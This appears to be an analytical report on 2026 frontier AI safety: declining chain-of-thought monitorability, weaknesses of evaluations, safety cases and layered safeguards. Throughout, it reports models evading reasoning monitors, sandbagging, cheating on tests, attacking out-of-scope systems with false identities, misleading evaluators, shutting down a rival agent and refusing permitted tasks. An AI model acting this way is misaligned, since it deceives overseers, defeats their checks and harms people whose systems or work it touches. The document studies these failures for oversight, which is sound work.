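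There is a good deal of evidence that models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Pretraining lowers a model's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of its average prediction error. An average error of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without a chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could do mathematics that takes a person about 30 minutes without writing any reasoning. Mowshowitz would have expected 5 to 9 minutes, given Astra's general ability. The institute cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

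Korbak attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning or a change of architecture. Mowshowitz thinks this would be very bad news if true, because a mistake by OpenAI would be much easier to fix. He doubts that the jump fully explains the fall, because the fall was larger than the earlier trend implied and because Astra's controllability increased during training, although OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced controllability.

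Later evidence partly supports him. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had a higher controllability score than any model that was current when he wrote in the autumn. Nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. So a model's control over its reasoning depends on how it was trained as well as how capable it is, and developers may be able to change their training methods.

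A network's design also affects how much work a model can do silently. Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends activations through some of the same layers again before the model writes a token. In the simplified example above, one extra trip through all 100 layers would allow 200 steps of silent work. OpenAI says that Astra uses little recurrent depth and that the effect on monitorability is small. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

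### Whether to stop while the method still works

Pachocki thinks the difficulties are "not necessarily insurmountable". OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the gains in controllability in future training runs, and whether it can encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to conceal things. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. But that will happen only if companies hold models back when their confidence falls. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had earlier withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but the reasons it gave concerned the model's conduct.

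Anthropic sees the same problem in its own models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, conceded in December that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally without showing it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He thinks developers can still track specific misconduct, such as a model escaping its sandbox, if they improve independent monitors as the models become more capable. This is plausible for actions, which leave evidence, but a more capable monitor still cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote.

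Critics think the decline already calls for more than further research. OpenAI's safety report says that if it continues, the company would "soon" have much less confidence in its monitors. Mowshowitz replies that the company should have lost much of that confidence already, and he expects that within a year the method will no longer do its present job. The day before Astra's release, Marcus had described harder-to-monitor models as crossing a red line, and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that capability must not advance at the expense of scrutiny. Those who want to stop scaling now argue partly from timing, because if each generation is harder to read than the last, people will never be in a better position to study these models than they are today.

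The decline also makes apparent improvements in alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 80% of Astra's, Astra misbehaved about 56% as often as Sol. If it caught 90% of Sol's but only 45% of Astra's, the two models misbehaved equally often, and the apparent improvement came entirely from poorer detection. Such a large fall in detection is unlikely for misbehaviour that shows in a model's actions, where OpenAI's monitors have improved. It is more plausible for misbehaviour that only the reasoning would reveal, such as underperforming on purpose.

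*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets two conditions for basing a safety argument on a model's written reasoning. The reasoning must stay readable, or another model must be able to translate it, and developers must show that the model could not cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. Better pretraining makes the second condition harder to meet, even if a company never grades the reasoning.

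This counts more against some ways of making AI more capable than others. The Russian business site Инк reports that OpenAI's research found a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. A company could therefore rely more on long, readable reasoning for capability, though it would also have to keep reinforcement learning from increasing controllability. Pachocki has since proposed perplexity as a shared measure for pacing, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

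If only one company accepts the extra burden, its rivals gain an advantage, which is why Kokotajlo wants a common standard. That standard would need to set a minimum level of monitorability. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what level would be enough. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability but did not specify a minimum.

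## What safety evaluations can and cannot show

Developers can only partly read a model's internals and its reasoning, but they can give it tasks and watch what it does. Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, such as whether it can break into a web browser. Propensity tests measure what it does when it has a choice, such as whether it breaks into a system nobody asked it to touch. Capability tests support the simplest argument for safety, which is that a model unable to attack a well-defended computer won't do so, whatever its aims. Once a model has that ability, its developer has to argue instead from the model's propensities and the safeguards around it, as OpenAI had to with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026.

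### Why a failed attempt does not prove inability

OpenAI asked its model GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with up to 64 sub-agents but no hints from experts. The model first succeeded after 29 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A one-day test would have recorded a failure. OpenAI calls its capability results a "lower bound" because better prompts, further training or a longer run might reveal greater capabilities.

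Refusals make a low score harder to interpret. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it declined to answer many of the questions, and a determined user might get around those refusals. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, the score is 90%. The true figure is between the two, so the test can't show which side of the warning level Astra is on.

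A model could also fail a test on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These results do not show that Astra has ever failed on purpose without being told to.

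Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw from its training, and used that one. Some early versions of the model also worked out how many correct answers to expect in a protein test, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has retired that test.

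### From a test result to a declared risk level

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

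OpenAI published the first announcement about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It therefore paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

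On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Because ExploitBench used flaws that Astra might have read about, OpenAI had built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then supervised attacks on real, hardened software. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so OpenAI asked it to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

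These results only partly fit the definition. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have read the definition strictly and left Astra at High. It was probably right to choose the more cautious reading, because one successful attack is stronger evidence of what a model can do than several failed ones.

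Under its framework, OpenAI then judges whether the safeguards for the declared level "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been too low.

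Biology evaluations depend even more on judgement. OpenAI ran four tests related to the Critical biological level and set a provisional warning score for each, in three cases after surveying 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four. For example, a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45 against a warning score of 0.75 when predicting how well certain bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI admits that such scores are difficult to set, and nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.74 would be unable to help design a pathogen. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with Claude Fable 5 in June. It treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

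### What a run of clean results proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each task, and testers run *n* independent tasks. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 10,000, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. Testers who see no failures in 10,000 tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, 100 million uses would mean 30,000 failures. The real number may be far smaller, but the tests can't show that.

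In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor never gave Astra its most serious flag, which marks an action as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same calculation, even if the monitor misses nothing, that result is consistent with up to 5,500 such actions in 100 million tasks.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Those 20,000 runs alone would have supported an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000, but the rate without the explanation was more than eleven times that bound.

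Two tests of Astra's behaviour during difficult hacking exercises gave very different results. In the first, OpenAI planted a tempting target that the model had no permission to attack in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In the second, the UK's AI Security Institute simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its methods in these simulations included inventing false identities and making useful contributions to an open-source project so that the maintainers would trust it and accept malicious code. OpenAI warns that its result doesn't establish how Astra would behave in other settings, and the institute's result supports this warning.

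Experience with released models has the same weakness as evidence. Years of harmless use provide a large sample, but the models in it were weaker and did easier work. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the absence of a big disaster so far only modestly lowers the estimate of a risk that keeps rising.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for propensity tests because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of principles against covert action, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more when the researchers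 made it less inclined to think so. Some of the improvement therefore came from recognising the test, but the researchers could not determine exactly how much.

At Astra's second-highest reasoning setting, Apollo found that 41.1% of samples contained reasoning that the model was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

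The rate was lower in OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work, which used real past tasks. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. To check whether this explained Astra's better record, OpenAI removed every task on which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the check only covers awareness that a model puts into words. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that this unspoken awareness can affect a model's behavior.

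Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows that no one can be hurt, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But a model that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. The institute notes that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before they acted outside their instructions.

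METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated and hid misconduct in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI caught it and told METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Three months later, Astra showed far fewer faults, recognised tests more often and was harder to monitor. Astra may be better behaved, but the results would look much the same if it had learned to avoid detection.

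### When models outgrow the measure

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how capable AI agents are. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. In a simplified version, the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ), where *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *H*. A ten-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, and doesn't mean the model can work unattended for ten hours.

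To estimate *H*, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, many pairs of *H* and *b* fit the results about equally well. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the next month it described the larger set as nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

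Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. METR detected a higher rate of it than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
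| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these choices is clearly right. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval extends past five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

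METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable approach in June 2026, but a trend is least useful for detecting the sudden jump that a safety test is supposed to catch.

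Even an accurate time horizon may exaggerate how useful a model is in an ordinary job, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work and agents do worse on messy tasks. It may also understate the danger of misuse, because an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 independent attempts.

Perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed as a shared measure for pacing, doesn't depend on finding harder tasks, and a model can't improve its score by stealing a hidden answer key. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, published by People Matters, reports that on about 1 December OpenAI proposed using perplexity with other evaluations to set capability thresholds. But according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and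 miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached similar conclusions in February, before most of these results. It found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. It also warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

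### A randomised trial in biology

Most biological evaluations measure how well a model answers questions, but the worry is what a person could do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this directly by randomly giving 153 people with little laboratory experience either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those without.

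This design is much stronger than a quiz because participants had to handle real materials and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in skill. The result offers some reassurance that AI did not turn novices into competent virologists in mid-2025. But the percentages represent four and five people. If AI had doubled the completion rate, to about ten people, a trial of this size would probably not have found a statistically significant difference. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

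The researchers ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. By September, OpenAI was releasing Astra, which scored 55.8% on a virology test where experts had averaged 22.1%. Scores on question-based tests don't show whether Astra would help a novice in a laboratory, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its decision to treat the model as High in biology. A company that waited for such a trial of every model would release models much more slowly than any company does now.

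### Evaluations that did real damage

To find out the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, set it very hard tasks and let it keep trying for a long time. A model that escapes the test environment is also most likely to do harm under these conditions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then found similar failures of its own and disclosed them at the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In a later safety report, Anthropic said that such incidents had increased its uncertainty about risk.

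These failures count against the assumption that a company can safely build a dangerous model to find out how dangerous it is. Better isolation reduces the risk. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra keeps the test environment offline throughout, and the AI Security Institute had other AI models simulate every response to Astra's actions, so Astra had no real systems to attack. But testers often have to give up some realism for safety. A model may notice that it is in a simulation, and a model without internet access can't show everything it would do online.

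### Whether caution makes up for weak tests

Developers accept much of this criticism but answer that they don't need perfect measurements, because they treat uncertain cases as dangerous, test repeatedly and bring in outsiders. OpenAI, for example, took the first approach with Astra's hacking ability, starting strict controls more than three weeks before it was sure it needed them.

This reply is fairly convincing for misuse. If a company overestimates a model's abilities and restricts who can use them, the main harm is inconvenience. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work defending computer systems. Outside testers can imitate criminals reasonably well, and when they find a way round the safeguards, the company can close it. The reply still depends on tests giving some sign of a dangerous ability in time, because a model gets no extra protection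 if the ability never appears in testing.

Safety evaluations can only measure a model that already exists, so caution about loss of control comes later than it should. OpenAI had already trained Astra and was using it internally when it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged the growing risks of developing and testing models internally.

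The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for a model's propensities. It lists deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards only as subjects for research, so an uncertain result on either does not automatically trigger a response. OpenAI has partly filled this gap by requiring Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and it was rewriting the framework by August.

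Repeated testing helps less with a model that recognises tests. If the model always behaves well when it detects one, even a million runs will only measure its behaviour under observation. Repetition can even make matters worse if developers keep training the model until it passes. METR wrote that ruling out that models are just getting better at evading monitors "requires deep access to internal systems", which a traditional pre-release test doesn't provide. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but also that the public should not treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight. The AI Security Institute ran out of time to test how well Astra's conduct as an agent can be monitored. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let evaluators work inside the companies, where they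 may learn more.

A developer that doesn't know whether a model is inclined to misbehave could assume that it will and check whether safeguards would stop it. OpenAI did some of this with Astra. It told the model to sabotage a copy of the company's systems without being noticed, and a specialised monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly on programming tasks, the first layer of its production monitoring caught only 2.1% of cases. This approach can therefore work against break-ins and other conspicuous acts, but it works much less well against a model that hides what it can do. The capability tests that are supposed to trigger these precautions would also be wrong for such a model.

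## Safety cases as grounds for continuing

A developer whose tests, monitors and interpretability tools are each unreliable can still argue that together they make the next step safe enough. Companies in some dangerous industries have to put that argument in writing as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. OpenAI now wants developers to produce something like a safety case before they continue a frontier training run. Anthropic publishes long arguments in a similar form about models it has already built.

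### From the top claim down to the evidence

Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new coding model on its own software for three months. The top claim of its safety case might be that the chance of a serious break-in by the model during that time is at most 10%. Three sub-claims support it: staff will give the model at most 100,000 tasks, the model attempts a break-in on at most one task in 100,000, and monitoring stops nine attempts in ten. At these limits, there would be an average of one attempt and 0.1 successful break-ins, so the chance of at least one success would be just under 10%. The company supports each sub-claim with evidence, such as usage records, test results and trials of the monitor on staged break-ins.

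The case also has to state its assumptions, so that someone who doubts the conclusion can at least see which one to dispute. One assumption here is that the model behaved normally during the tests. If it recognised the tests, and attempts break-ins ten times as often in real use, the chance rises to about 63%, even though the company has reported every test result accurately.

Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate about this as nascent.

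Austin Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) why safety cases are hard to transfer to AI. According to Long, engineers first draw a boundary around the system to settle which parts of the world the designer has to answer for. They then state the conditions under which they claim it is safe, and they usually consider its intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. Each step is hard to apply to an AI agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stray login credentials from the internet and a message board they had improvised, and few designers would have included either within the boundary. A general-purpose model has no short list of operating conditions. Leaving out attackers is also a strange choice when the main worry is that the system itself may work against its makers.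 Long thinks that anyone who tries to apply the engineers' methods runs into unsolved scientific questions about how such agents work.

### What OpenAI asks for

On 28 September 2026, days after a model in training had got past its network restrictions, OpenAI wrote that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and published guidelines for what they should contain.

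The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the technical guidelines, including reviewing training data both by hand and with AI, penalising models that exploit their test environments, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. Such thresholds could give a safety case real force, provided the company sets them before the run begins and cannot change them afterwards.

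Other guidelines, which Mowshowitz summarises, concern people. Under them, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have to approve a run. Staff can record dissents, including "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. The company lists the remaining risks and keeps the ability to pause the run or go back to an earlier version of the model. After an incident, it looks for the root cause and publishes what it found. Mowshowitz thinks this would be far better than current practice, but he doesn't think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. A company that records only successful escapes will underestimate how often its models try to escape.

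The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI described a broader system that requires one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. As the model gains wider access, the company relies less on containment and more on alignment. This order is sensible, since training gives the company time to gather evidence about alignment. But the case for release then depends most on how well a model's values will hold up outside training, and there is little evidence about that.

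Some sub-claims are easier to check. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家. But someone has to give that order, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The relevant response time for a safety case is therefore closer to an hour than to 35 seconds, unless staff react faster than the rules require. An hour may be enough to catch a spreadsheet agent that is looking for a way onto the internet, but it is a long time when hundreds of agents are already inside another company's systems.

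On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. The Turkish news site Anews reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each agreed capability threshold, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would therefore have to provide evidence about a model before it exists, which is the right time to require it but also when the least evidence is available.

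### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section on misalignment is structured much like a safety case, with eight main claims, several of which have sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations.

The argument considers three kinds of misalignment: faults Anthropic already knows about, faults it has missed because they appear only in certain contexts, and severe misalignment that affects everything a model does without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic claims that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the first two kinds, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from the third. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on another claim, that the third kind is very unlikely to exist.

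Four lines of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. Anthropic judges that two of these, taken individually, make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic starts at a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and that each line of evidence is three times as probable if the model is sound as if it is not. Four independent lines would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four reflect a single observation, such as that Claude behaves well when people are watching, the chance falls only to about 8%.

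The limitations Anthropic lists point to this problem. It says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The second limitation makes it especially awkward to use the report to justify a larger model, since Anthropic is conceding that the findings on Mythos 5 may not apply to a successor.

The company's overall rating has got worse. In February, Anthropic put the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would take autonomous actions contributing to a later catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". On 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated alignment risk as very low, the same rating the company had given Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, and reported no new concerning alignment properties. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a qualification that the risk was higher than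 for models released before Mythos Preview. Three weeks after that system card, the August report raised the rating to "low". In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low.

The change came between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 didn't cause it. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes it to what Mythos 5 did in controlled tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model misled evaluators and users about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of test environments. When several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival. It also refused some permitted tasks that it judged unethical, which can look like good conduct but makes a model harder to predict. Cybersecurity tests added to the concern by suggesting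 that the model might use whatever access it found and make its actions harder for monitors to see.

Opus 5.5, meanwhile, did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the company had widened its alignment tests to include impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. The record score is compatible with a rating worse than July's, because the rating has to allow for faults that the audit would miss. Anthropic deserves credit for not lowering the rating in response to the better score.

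The rating's effect on decisions is less clear. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 less than six weeks after raising the rating. The company had slowed some of its work over the summer, but Mowshowitz reads its safety framework as a plan that the company can change at any time and that leaves the public relying mainly on trust. A safety case can be a ground for continuing only if some possible result would have been a ground for stopping, and readers who see a rating move from "very low" to "low" can't tell how much further it would have to rise before Anthropic stopped.

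### When safeguards fail together

OpenAI calls its approach "defense in depth", meaning that if one layer of protection fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. Suppose a company has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three in 5% of cases, and that they fail independently in the rest. All three then miss the same action about 5.1% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), roughly fifty times as often.

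Improving the individual layers hardly helps. If each one missed only 1% of actions outside those cases, the combined miss rate would still be 5.0%. Halving the frequency of the common cause instead would lower it to 2.6%.

Testing each safeguard separately doesn't reveal the problem either. A company might find that each of its three layers misses 10% of staged attacks, whether the layers fail independently or half of each layer's misses come from one shared cause. All three layers would miss the same attack 0.1% of the time in the first case and about 5% of the time in the second. Staging a hundred attacks against all the layers at once would probably distinguish the two cases, since at a 5% rate the chance that none gets through is below 1%. But the staged attacks would have to trigger the shared cause.

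OpenAI's three main safeguards are alignment, monitoring and security, and several things could weaken them together. The most obvious is greater capability. A model that gets better at hacking is harder to contain, and if the same training makes it better at controlling its written reasoning, it is also harder to monitor. OpenAI saw both improvements in GPT-6 Astra. Evaluation awareness could also affect several safeguards. A model that behaves well only during tests can appear aligned, and it can make the monitors appear reliable because the tests contain little misconduct for them to miss.

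OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and says this will let all three safeguards grow along with the capability of the models they protect against. That is an advantage when people can't read millions of tokens in time, but one flaw in training could affect both the guarded model and the models guarding it. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a mild version of this problem when the model they used to read the transcripts tended to adopt the attackers' point of view.

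A management decision can also be a shared cause of failure. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test that led to that attack, the model's training had rewarded breaking out of bounds, and monitoring did not stop the attack in time. In hindsight, the layers of protection were much less independent than they would have looked on a diagram.

Some layers have different weaknesses. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet works the same way regardless of the model's goals, although a configuration error can undo it, as happened in September. OpenAI's monitors now include classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token, so they don't rely entirely on what the model writes. In a good safety case, the company would identify what could defeat both layers in each pair and explain how it has tested for this. A company that multiplies the layers' separate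 failure rates without doing this is assuming that they fail independently, which it needs to show.

### Westover's objections

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Alek Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that safety cases are the wrong basis for deciding how fast to develop AI. Under the scheme Westover criticizes, a company has to argue convincingly before deploying a model that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has met their concerns.

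He begins with a thought experiment that grants the scheme far more than it could have. Imagine a magic box that always answers correctly whether deploying a given model in a given way would do direct harm. Westover argues that it would still be a mistake to stop only when the box gives a warning:

- Thieves could take a company's model, or the methods for making one, and use them without any safeguards. The box only answers questions about the company's own deployment, so it would allow work to continue behind poor security.
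- A company that promises to stop later is hard to believe, whereas one that slows down now shows rivals and governments that it means it. A halt that begins only when the box gives a warning may also leave too little time to negotiate anything international.
- Companies would have a reason to release less and to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave. The public would then know less about what the best models can do.

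He compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Westover grants that poor security against theft doesn't obviously require a pause today, since a company might do better to continue until its models can help secure its systems, and pause then. But he objects that the scheme leaves out the question of whether poor security calls for a pause.

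The second objection is that real auditors have no magic box, and nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases will therefore rest on confusing and disputed judgements, and Westover expects commercial pressure to bias those judgements towards approving dangerous models.

The 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod is a precedent for that fear. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the danger, largely because everyone involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

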